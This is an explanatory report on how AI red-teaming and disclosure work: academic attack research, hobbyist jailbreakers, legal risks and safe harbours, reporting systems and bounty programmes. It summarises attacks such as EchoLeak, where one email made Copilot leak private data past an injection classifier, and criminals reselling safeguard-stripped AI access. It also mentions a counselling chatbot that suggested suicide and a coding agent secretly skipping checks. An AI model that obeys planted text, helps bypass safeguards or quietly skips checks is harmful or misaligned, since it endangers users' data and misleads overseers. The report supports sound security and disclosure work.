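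When a paper leaves out the model's version, readers can't tell what success rate to expect from an attack. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 1,000 attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 4.6 percent succeeded on one and 16.1 percent on the other.

Some pitfalls are almost unavoidable, so finding one in every paper is less damning than it sounds. For example, an academic can't check whether a commercial model has already seen the test questions if the company keeps its training data secret. The papers are also from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and later authors may be more careful.

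Most of these criticisms affect comparisons much more than discoveries. If someone gets accurate instructions for a weapon from a model, the flaw is real even if the paper gives the wrong success rate for the attack. The rate matters when a company chooses between two defences, or when a reader wants to know whether models are getting safer.

Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can answer that last question. They subtitled their paper with the claim that research on attacks and defences for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". Success was clearly defined in older work on image classifiers, where the attacker changed each pixel by a tiny amount to make the program label a cat as a dog. With language models, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer, and an attacker may type anything. People still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so a developer can't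 rely on a program to find the worst case. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which prevents others from repeating an experiment.

Rando and colleagues accept that new models may be harder to break than old ones with an average attack, but say the worst case has barely improved. By late 2026 this looks too pessimistic for the best-protected models. FAR.AI's testers couldn't break Claude Fable 5 on their budget, and making attacks harder protects people even if a sufficiently determined attacker still gets through. However, developers and their paid testers did much of the work behind this progress, so we can't conclude that academic papers produced it.

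### The case for attack research

A team that invents a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, but another team can publish a paper by doing so. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers had quickly shown that the tests of most proposed defences for image classifiers and similar systems were incorrect or incomplete. Those attacks served the public, because companies might otherwise have relied on defences that didn't work.

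Academics have also built shared tests. JailbreakBench gives researchers a common set of requests and rules for comparing new attacks with earlier ones. Its creators gave their results to leading AI companies before publishing them, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published attacks into programs and runs them under the same conditions, which addresses some of Chouldechova and colleagues' complaints. Its creators acknowledge that the system could make the attacks easier to misuse.

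Another argument is that academics are independent of the companies they test, so they can publish a result that embarrasses a developer without losing a client. This independence has limits, though. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people to interview, they identified 107 relevant data collections and code repositories. Of these, 39 came from academia alone and 34 from academics working with companies. The paper by Rando and colleagues lists two of its four authors at Anthropic and two at the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

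Attack research has sometimes led directly to a fix. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk, as Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) recount in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. The researchers still got a publication, and other developers could learn from the method.

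But OpenAI had an unusually strong interest in fixing this flaw, because it exposed the company's own property. An earlier team found that invisible characters could disrupt several commercial language systems. Piao and colleagues note that the team received little response and that most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time. A sound academic attack seems most likely to change a developer's practice when the developer would have wanted to fix the flaw anyway.

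Rando and colleagues suggest that authors should say whether a paper shows a real danger to users or tries to advance scientific understanding. Showing a danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure "harmfulness" precisely, but scientific work should study a narrow problem with a clear definition of success. Reviewers who applied this standard would have to reject many papers that only slightly improve the score on a familiar benchmark, since those papers serve neither purpose.

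### Do academics tell developers first?

Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. None stated that the authors had notified a developer before publication, and 41 did not discuss ethics.

Some of the 80 teams may have notified someone who could fix the problem without mentioning it in their papers. Others may have had no such person to notify, since many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older ones such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The survey's search terms also included "adversarial" and "backdoor" but not "jailbreak", so it offers little evidence about how people who jailbreak current chatbots behave.

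*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found a similar pattern in 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half of the papers released their code or prompts, and three reported contacting the model's provider about dangerous abilities. Most of the papers used a model to attack other systems, so it is less clear that the provider needed a warning.

Individual papers from 2026 show how far practice still varies:

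- The researchers behind *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) wrote to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January, before submitting their paper.
- The author of *ADVERSA* (2026) notified nobody, on the grounds that the successful techniques were already widely known, and withheld the exact prompts.
- In *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated way to find jailbreaks, the researchers say they intend to notify companies of new kinds of attack in future work.
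- The team behind *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported its attack and is holding back the findings to give companies time. It had trouble finding the right place to report, and when it emailed individual researchers at Anthropic, one answered.

Academics gain little from notifying developers before they publish a flaw. Lent and colleagues recommend doing so 60 to 90 days ahead, and during that time a rival may publish the same idea. The developer may also block the attack, which is good for users but leaves reviewers unable to reproduce the result. And if an author tests ten companies' models to make a paper more convincing, someone has to write to all ten and answer their questions, even if a program runs the tests.

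Conferences could change this with little effort by asking every author whether they gave notice and, if not, why. *ADVERSA* shows that there can be a reasonable answer, since another measurement of a framing trick that has been public for years doesn't make the trick more dangerous.

### Independent testers and the first hours after a release

Many independent testers post their jailbreaks on social media without going through the developer or peer review. The best study of their motives is *Summon a demon and bind it*, by Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025). They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, starting with the most active participants in online discussions. The interviewees included professors, professional security testers, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

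Most did this testing in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another described getting trapped in an hour or two of unplanned trial and error. Some were worried about the technology. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive didn't have his models under control. Another publicised prompt injection because it had no fix and he thought developers should know which products not to build.

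Attention and job prospects also mattered. About 100,000 people saw one interviewee's post. Another admitted to a "banal" motive: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." That hope was realistic because developers urgently needed people with these skills, and it still is. Gray Swan's contests now offer a more formal route to such work. A public record of breaking new models gives testers evidence of their skill before anyone invites them to paid work.

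The interviews are good evidence of why people share jailbreaks openly, but they can't show how many others keep or sell theirs, because people with criminal plans are unlikely to have volunteered. The interviews are also nearly four years old. Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, which would rarely be enough against the best-protected models today.

Publishing a flaw quickly brings attention. Inie and colleagues write that flaws became public within hours of each major company's release of a new model. A tester who waits for the developer's reply may find that someone else has already posted the same flaw and received the credit. Bounties with confidentiality agreements don't compete well with publishing, because a tester has to give up that attention to earn the money.

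When a tester publishes a flaw, the developer may learn of it at the same moment as everyone who might misuse it. How much this matters depends on the flaw. A private warning would achieve nothing if the tester has only got a chatbot to write a rude poem, but even a few days' notice could be valuable if the method also unlocks help with a biological weapon. Testers can reduce the danger by posting evidence of success and withholding the method, as Barton-Cooper did. But the community that Inie and colleagues describe works by copying and changing one another's prompts, so a tester who withholds the text gives the others nothing to build on. Its members also faced little social pressure to hold back. Only one interviewee mentioned being criticised for publishing a jailbreak, and it had happened once.

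Public posting has also helped developers. Professional red-teamers told Inie and colleagues that they had built their collections of techniques by following posts on Twitter. A developer can read the same posts for free, and a public post is harder to ignore than an email to a safety address.

Flaws get more attention when a stranger can understand them from one picture. Such flaws don't always involve an attack. One interviewee was testing a counselling chatbot by telling it about ordinary problems when it suggested that he kill himself. Finding this failure took no technical skill, and anyone could see why it was serious. If he had found a coding agent that secretly skipped an occasional check, few people scrolling through X would have opened the records that proved it.

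## Can outsiders test AI systems without being sued or banned?

Usually they can, but only because developers tolerate it. An outsider who tests a model without permission could in principle be sued or prosecuted under US anti-hacking law, or sued for breaking a digital lock on copyrighted software. The more immediate risk is that the developer suspends the tester's account for breaking its terms of service. In their 2024 paper on safe harbours, Longpre and colleagues wrote that they knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public interest research.

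A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue good-faith testers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. A researcher who has only the legal kind may still lose access to the model halfway through a project.

### Hacking, copyright locks and terms of service

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. The law clearly covers breaking into a stranger's ChatGPT account, but it is doubtful whether it covers typing a jailbreak into your own account, since the developer let you in. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. A tester with a paid account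 could make a similar argument, though this would be harder for someone who had opened a new account after a ban.

The boundary between authorized and unauthorized access is still unsettled. *Policy Pulse* (August 2026), a security policy newsletter, advised readers to watch for a definition of "authorized" access in forthcoming government procedures, because courts would probably cite it.

The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in 2022, when it announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a tester must be looking for or fixing a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science office that this policy doesn't explicitly cover AI red teaming for harms unrelated to security. A researcher who checks whether a model gives women worse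 career advice is therefore less clearly protected than one who checks whether it leaks passwords. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing either of them.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. The ban can apply even if the use of the work doesn't infringe copyright, as the law firm Tucker Law explains in *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026). The law allows civil suits, and wilful circumvention for profit can be a crime. In AI testing, the clearest case would be breaking the encryption on a model inside a phone app to study it.

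Terms of service cover much of what red-teamers do. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of popular AI systems prohibited jailbreaking and other methods of bypassing safety filters, which testers have to try. The terms also let developers close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

The table gives a rough idea of which tests each rule might reach. Few of the answers are certain.

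| Test | Anti-hacking law | Copyright locks | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing jailbreaks into one's own account | Doubtful | Probably not | Usually a breach |
| Opening a new account after a ban | Possible | Probably not | Usually a breach |
| Hijacking a stranger's agent with planted text | Likely | Probably not | Usually a breach |
| Breaking into a company's servers | Yes | Possible | Usually a breach |
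| Decrypting a model inside an app | Possible | Likely, unless an exemption applies | Usually a breach |
| Attacking a downloaded model | No | No | Depends on the licence |

Longpre and colleagues give the most detail about suspensions at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, had tested the generator with the scientist Gary Marcus and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation and gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

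Midjourney also added a warning to its terms for people who knowingly infringe copyright at its expense: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning seems aimed at people who use the product to copy, but a tester can hardly demonstrate plagiarism without producing a copied image. Licences for downloadable models can include similar conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

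When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A company defending itself against a large claim will use whatever arguments it has, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue an academic. A cautious university lawyer might still advise a researcher to test another model.

A small risk of suspension can cancel out a small reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing an account would cost a tester $5,000 in interrupted work and that a week of testing carries a 5 percent chance of suspension. The expected loss is $250, as much as the recent average award from OpenAI's safety bounty. If documenting a rare failure takes thousands of suspicious requests and raises the chance of suspension to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $1,000. Someone who needs the account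 for other work might therefore skip the riskier test.

### What developers promised in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They concluded that existing safe harbours protected security research but not other good-faith research. For example, a company might promise not to sue someone who found a way into other people's accounts, but make no such promise to someone who got its model to produce hate speech or false medical claims.

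OpenAI was a partial exception. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the researchers still found it unclear which activities these terms covered. The speed of this change suggests some of the gaps were oversights. A company lawyer adapting a standard policy for website bugs may not think about people who test a chatbot for bias.

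Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. This makes a promise to protect good-faith researchers much less valuable, because a company is most tempted to doubt a researcher's motives when the finding embarrasses it.

Researchers also had few ways to contest a suspension. In the comparison, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, and only Google and Inflection gave users an explanation when they enforced their rules. Some companies ran special access programmes for researchers, but often didn't tell applicants that they had been turned down. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

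This comparison is dated, because several of the companies have since opened new programmes to outsiders. OpenAI's safety bounty invites the public to look for ways its agents can be hijacked, and Anthropic accepts reports from anyone of jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Such an invitation gives some legal protection even without a safe harbour, since a company would struggle to convince a judge that a tester who followed its published rules lacked authorisation. However, the invitation doesn't cover research on flaws outside the programme's scope, and it doesn't guarantee that the tester's account will stay open.

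### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research on computer programs. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petition proposed another for research into the trustworthiness of AI. Its supporters included Longpre, his co-author Kevin Klyman and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research. They wanted an exemption "not limited to security or safety", according to Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the record of their meeting with the Office. That would have covered research into bias, for example. HackerOne notes that the Justice Department had supported protecting researchers who test generative models for bias.

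The Copyright Office refused the request, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. But in its explanation, it stated that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. The campaigners had asked for this clarification, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news". People need an exemption only if they are breaking a digital lock, and someone who rewords a question until a chatbot answers it is still using the ordinary interface.

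Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that people had often used section 1201 to retaliate against security researchers. In his view, those who act in good faith can now use the listed techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". That is roughly right, but a court could still disagree with the Office, and a researcher who must break encryption to study a model for bias gained nothing from the decision. More importantly, the decision concerns only one law. Even a full exemption would not have excused a breach of contract or unauthorised access to a computer, so it would not have saved Southen's account.

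Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030.

The Copyright Office has sorted 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) lists six of them, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six concerns testing AI systems, though one of the other four might. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026, and hearings will follow in spring 2027. If nobody petitioned for an AI research exemption this time, campaigners will probably have to wait for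 the round that ends in 2030.

The Office did discuss AI training data in its October notice. Gayed quotes its statement that an existing exemption lets researchers break digital locks to compile such data. The exemption applies only to researchers at non-profit institutions, under certain conditions. An academic may therefore have clearer permission to unlock books to train a model than to unlock a finished model to check it for bias.

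### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and waive restrictive terms of service to a limited extent. It also agrees to support a researcher if someone else sues them over the authorised work (HackerOne (2026)). HackerOne has had similar terms for conventional security research since 2022. The new terms also cover unintended outputs and ways around a model's safety training, whether or not they threaten anyone's security.

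The terms address several of the complaints from 2024. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. The protection should apply from the start of the research, without the tester having to accept any terms first. If the two sides disagree about good faith, they should refer to common practice in security research. The guidance provides no arbitrator, so a serious dispute could still end up in court.

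New programmes on HackerOne get the conventional safe harbour by default, but a company has to opt in to the one for AI. Once it does, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, so the company can't quietly drop it when it receives an embarrassing report.

The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Adopting it doesn't add any products to the programme's scope, so a company could display the badge on a programme that covers its website but not its model. Testing for flaws that transfer between models is also harder to protect. Barton-Cooper tested models from seven developers. He would have needed safe harbour from all seven to be fully protected, and his legal risk would have depended on the company that offered the least protection.

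HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any AI developer that has adopted the terms. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers don't have to adopt the terms. HackerOne also has a commercial reason to promote the idea, since the terms are available only to its customers and more testing means more business. Still, Longpre and colleagues, who don't sell bounty programmes, had proposed very similar commitments two years earlier.

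The following table compares these terms with the government's measures and with the 2024 proposal.

| Protection | Security research | Safety and bias research | Account suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | No federal charges | Not explicitly covered | Not covered |
| Copyright exemption for security research | Tester may break a lock | Not covered, but common techniques need no exemption | Not covered |
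| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Adopting company won't sue over tests of its AI | Adopting company won't sue | Limited waiver of terms of service |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Company won't sue | Company won't sue | "All reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts, with appeals |

The last column has the weakest entries, even though suspension is the penalty testers have faced most often. A waiver of the terms may prevent a company from treating a test as a breach, but an automated filter that closes accounts can't identify good-faith testers. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to reinstate anyone suspended by mistake.

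A company can promise not to sue or ban researchers itself, but it can't bind prosecutors or other developers. Some tests are also crimes regardless of motive. In some places, for example, it is illegal to prompt an image generator for certain kinds of content, even to check whether its filters work. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to publish guidance for red-teamers who study illegal content.

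Legislation could protect a researcher from several companies at once. Latvia's defence ministry consulted until 28 August 2026 on adding a safe harbour for researchers to its National Cyber Security Law, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse*. But if the final text follows the usual definition of security research, it may not help someone who tests a chatbot for bias any more than the American policy does.

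### Would attackers hide behind a safe harbour?

A developer might reasonably worry that anyone caught asking for help with a weapon would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal safe harbour depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Under their proposal, researchers must report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not harm users, and if they come across personal data they must stop, report it and delete their copies. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it on a victim would break these conditions, and the company could still sue.

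This is a good answer for lawsuits. A company gives up very little by promising not to sue people who follow these rules, because criminals have more to fear from the police than from a civil claim. Someone could still report one flaw to look respectable and keep a more valuable one to sell, but they can already do that under any bug bounty.

A promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep safely. Barton-Cooper's 179 questions, asked once of each of the 23 models he tested, come to more than 4,000 requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Such requests look the same on a developer's monitoring system whether the sender is preparing a paper or an attack. If the company waits to see how the sender uses the answers, it may discover an attack too late to stop it.

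Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. In the first, universities, non-profits or a public body such as the US National AI Research Resource would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta has already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for researchers who study its social media data. In the second, the developer would suspend accounts as usual but run an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

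A developer that relies on appeals alone may reinstate more people who should stay banned than genuine researchers. Suppose it suspends 10,000 accounts for dangerous requests, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If everyone appeals, and reviewers recognise 90 percent of the researchers but wrongly believe 2 percent of the others, they reinstate 90 researchers and 198 others. In practice, many of those 9,900 others would not appeal, but a determined attacker would. Approving researchers in advance avoids most of this problem because reviewers have fewer applicants and more time to check them.

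The proposal's drawback is that it excludes people without an institution. A university held responsible for misuse will prefer its own professors to an unknown hobbyist, although some of the best jailbreakers have no credentials in the field. That exclusion is probably acceptable for biological weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict their biology bounties to approved applicants. Under the proposal, however, developers would no longer choose their own critics. Requiring approval in advance would be excessive for testing whether a chatbot insults people, and a working appeals process should be enough.

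Having no safe harbour also carries a risk. Longpre and colleagues point out that suspensions discourage honest researchers from studying the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. Suspensions deter attackers less, because an attacker who loses an account can buy another with a stolen card.

### Do safe harbours change what people test?

Almost all the evidence that legal and account risks discourage AI testing comes from researchers' own accounts. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test, then copy that person's limits. Some share sensitive results only with close contacts, so other researchers can't check the results and the public hears late or not at all. They acknowledge that their informal sample leaves out anyone the risks had already driven away. The sample could therefore understate the problem,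 but it could also overstate it, because people campaigning for a safe harbour may remember bad experiences best.

In their experience, most independent red teaming in early 2024 focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which testers could run on their own computers. Researchers may have chosen Llama to avoid having their accounts suspended, but it was also free and open to inspection. Fear of suspension explains the popularity of OpenAI's models less well, since researchers knew that the company sometimes suspended accounts. They tested its models anyway because so many people used them and because OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules.

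The data are better for conventional software, but the findings are mixed. Fear of liability had kept many finders in HackerOne's survey silent, but Laszka and colleagues saw no clear benefit from a clause on legal action. These findings could both be true, because a company that runs a public bounty has already told finders that it wants their reports, so the clause may reassure few of them. The fearful finders in the survey were dealing with companies that had not said whether they wanted reports. If AI testing works the same way, a safe harbour would matter most at developers with no programme covering the flaw in question.

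HackerOne is well placed to measure whether the AI safe harbour affects the reports companies receive. It can see when each customer adopts the safe harbour and how many reports of each kind arrive before and after, and it could compare these customers with others that haven't adopted it. A company may raise its rewards in the same month it adopts the safe harbour, so HackerOne would need to account for that. The comparison would also miss people who publish their findings without reporting them.

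Any effect of a technical safe harbour would probably depend on the kind of flaw. Someone testing for weapons jailbreaks has to send requests that the developer's filters are designed to catch, so the project may be impossible without that protection. Someone testing whether a coding agent secretly skips its checks can give it thousands of ordinary programming tasks without raising suspicion, and is much more likely to run out of money than to lose an account.

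## Where does a flaw go once it has been found?

A reported flaw often reaches only one developer, even if other companies' models share it. A flaw found under contract goes to the client, and secrecy clauses usually keep it there. Other flaws end up on social media, in a commercial database or in a criminal's tools. The European Union and California require companies to report some serious incidents, but mostly only after someone has been harmed.

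### One flaw, several forms

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that jailbreaks models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each company has its own reporting form, and some outside organisations would want to know too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) compares 12 reporting systems, seven of which appear in this table.

| Reporting system | Accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
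|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in its systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content reports | Safety incidents in its systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
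| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes |

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps finders and companies deal with vulnerabilities that affect several products. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI called MITRE ATLAS.

To warn all three companies about the jailbreak, the tester would have to fill in at least 19 required fields, mostly with the same information, if they used OpenAI's form for content. The tester would also need to pick the right forms. OpenAI has more than one form for some kinds of flaw, and Google's bounty accepts only three of its four categories of prompt attack. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or which flaws to send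 to them.

The 12 systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. These counts describe policies, not what happens to a report. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

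A longer reporting form isn't necessarily worse. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of whom worked for AI developers. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, and how and in which country the user accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, because that affects how quickly they have to respond, but only CERT's and Google's forms included that question.

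The researchers built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, with up to 30 questions, six of them required. It shows only the questions relevant to the flaw, then suggests recipients. The finder can download the report or send the same machine-readable file to any they choose from dozens of developers, government agencies and incident databases. The form keeps no copy, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal. It also blocks sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw, and directs the finder to the proper authorities.

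People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. But there is no good evidence yet that developers use it. The paper gives no figures for reports that developers have received or acted on this way, and leaves the effect on reporting rates to future research.

FLARE-AI also does more for finders than for recipients. If one submission sends a mistaken or AI-written report to twenty organisations, all twenty have to spend time checking it. A standard format can't make a developer answer, as Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI shows.

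### When should a finder publish?

Coordinated disclosure normally comes with a deadline, often 90 days, after which the finder publishes the flaw. The threat of publication discourages the company from delaying a fix. Customers also learn from the publication that they need to install the fix, and once they have, attackers can do little to them with the published details.

A fixed disclosure deadline works badly for a jailbreak that affects several developers. Suppose one company blocks it in two weeks, another takes five months and a third never does. If the finder publishes after 90 days, attackers can use the jailbreak against the two slower companies. But if the finder waits for every company to fix it, the deadline puts no pressure on any of them. Identifying every affected company is also difficult because, as Longpre and Appel point out, companies often build other developers' models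 into their products without the public knowing. Longpre and Appel would have a central body set the date.

A single developer may also have no complete repair to offer. Publishing the flaw then gives attackers a working method while customers have no fix to install. A developer can address other AI flaws in much less than 90 days by adding a filter on its own servers, which requires nothing from customers. If the developer replaces the model in the meantime, someone has to test the new one for the same flaw.

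0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, has different publication rules for flaws in AI applications and flaws in the models themselves. Under its October 2026 terms, the maker of an application gets up to 120 days to fix a flaw before 0DIN publishes it. If the company doesn't respond to three messages over two weeks, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. Model flaws have no deadline. 0DIN publishes them once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that they no longer materially affect mainstream models. This keeps working jailbreaks away from attackers, but it also lets a model developer ignore a warning without facing a publication deadline.

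### EchoLeak and the limits of a fix

The usual process worked fairly well for EchoLeak, a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how a single email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack had to get past several defences, including a classifier meant to catch planted instructions.

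The security firm Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz, and the details came out in June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue that security teams use to make sure they are talking about the same vulnerability. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use and that customers didn't need to do anything. Even so, the repair took at least three months.

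EchoLeak was easier to deal with than a jailbreak because one company controlled the whole product, and nobody could argue that an assistant should send private data to strangers. The attack also depended on several steps, so Microsoft could stop it by blocking one of them, even if Copilot still sometimes followed planted text. The fix did not protect other companies' products. Willison (2025) had already seen the same kind of data theft in a dozen of them, and he expects it wherever an AI system can read private data, encounter an attacker's text and send information out.

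Barton-Cooper's jailbreak could not be fixed in one place. Each developer had to train its own model or filter to resist it, and a later model could be vulnerable again. Companies that use Copilot can quickly confirm that Microsoft has fixed EchoLeak, but those that build products on the models Barton-Cooper tested can't easily check whether newer versions resist his jailbreak. They can read how often it worked, but he has sensibly withheld the text they would need to test it.

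### Selling a flaw to Mozilla

0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* covers models from 14 named organisations, including 12 OpenAI models and nine Anthropic models. In June 2026, 0DIN offered $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, which gets a model to give a forbidden answer, $2,500 for escaping the protected environment in which a model runs code, and $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading information in what a model reads or produces. The top reward was $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Like most companies' own bounties, 0DIN therefore pays more for flaws that threaten a developer's property than for jailbreaks.

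0DIN attracts finders mainly because it pays for flaws that developers exclude. Google pays nothing for a Gemini jailbreak by itself, while 0DIN might pay $1,000. Two of 0DIN's rules also reduce the risk of unpaid work. A finder can send a short summary and hear within three working days whether the flaw qualifies and roughly how much it could earn. If two people report the same flaw within a week, they share the bounty, provided the flaw is at least moderately severe.

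The bounty programme 0DIN accepts only flaws that nobody has reported or published, so a finder who warns the developer first may lose the payment. A finder who signs a contract must keep the details confidential until 0DIN publishes, which could take years for a model flaw. In the meantime, 0DIN sends the developer an overview and offers the full report on request. A developer that overlooks this first message may therefore never see the details.

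0DIN makes money by selling products based on these reports. Its *Jailbreak Feed* is a subscription service for companies that want to test or protect their own AI products. The free plan shows how severe each flaw is and which models it affects, but the prompts and responses require a paid plan. 0DIN's *Product Updates* also lists a public collection of disclosures from May 2026, so people who don't subscribe benefit too.

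This business gives 0DIN a mild conflict of interest, because an attack is worth more to subscribers while it still works. But a company whose chatbot runs on someone else's model can't fix that model, and it may need to know about current attacks long before the developer acts. The greater danger is that an attacker could subscribe, so 0DIN has to be careful about whom it accepts.

### Criminal sales and exploit brokers

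Criminals have sold access to commercial AI models with the safeguards bypassed. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of one such group, which the company calls Storm-2139, gathered customers' login credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI accounts. They then altered what the services would do and resold the access, with instructions for producing forbidden content. Some members wrote the tools, others supplied them at various prices and levels of service, and users often made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

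Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. teiss reports evidence that the group had also targeted services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201, the same laws that honest testers worry about.

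Microsoft's published accounts don't give the group's earnings. Someone who wrote to the company's lawyers described a service with over 3,500 users and thefts from Microsoft's cloud that might have reached millions of dollars. Suspected members were blaming one another at the time, so this figure is not reliable. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* later reported that the company had cut off the group's revenue but gave no amount.

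Even an exact revenue figure wouldn't show what the jailbreaks were worth, because customers were also paying for stolen computing time and ready-made tools. Some people pay for access alone. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, whose developers don't allow their use in China. The resellers advertise openly, take payment through WeChat or Alipay and pass each request through accounts registered abroad. That trade is evidence of demand for American models, but not of demand for flaws in them.

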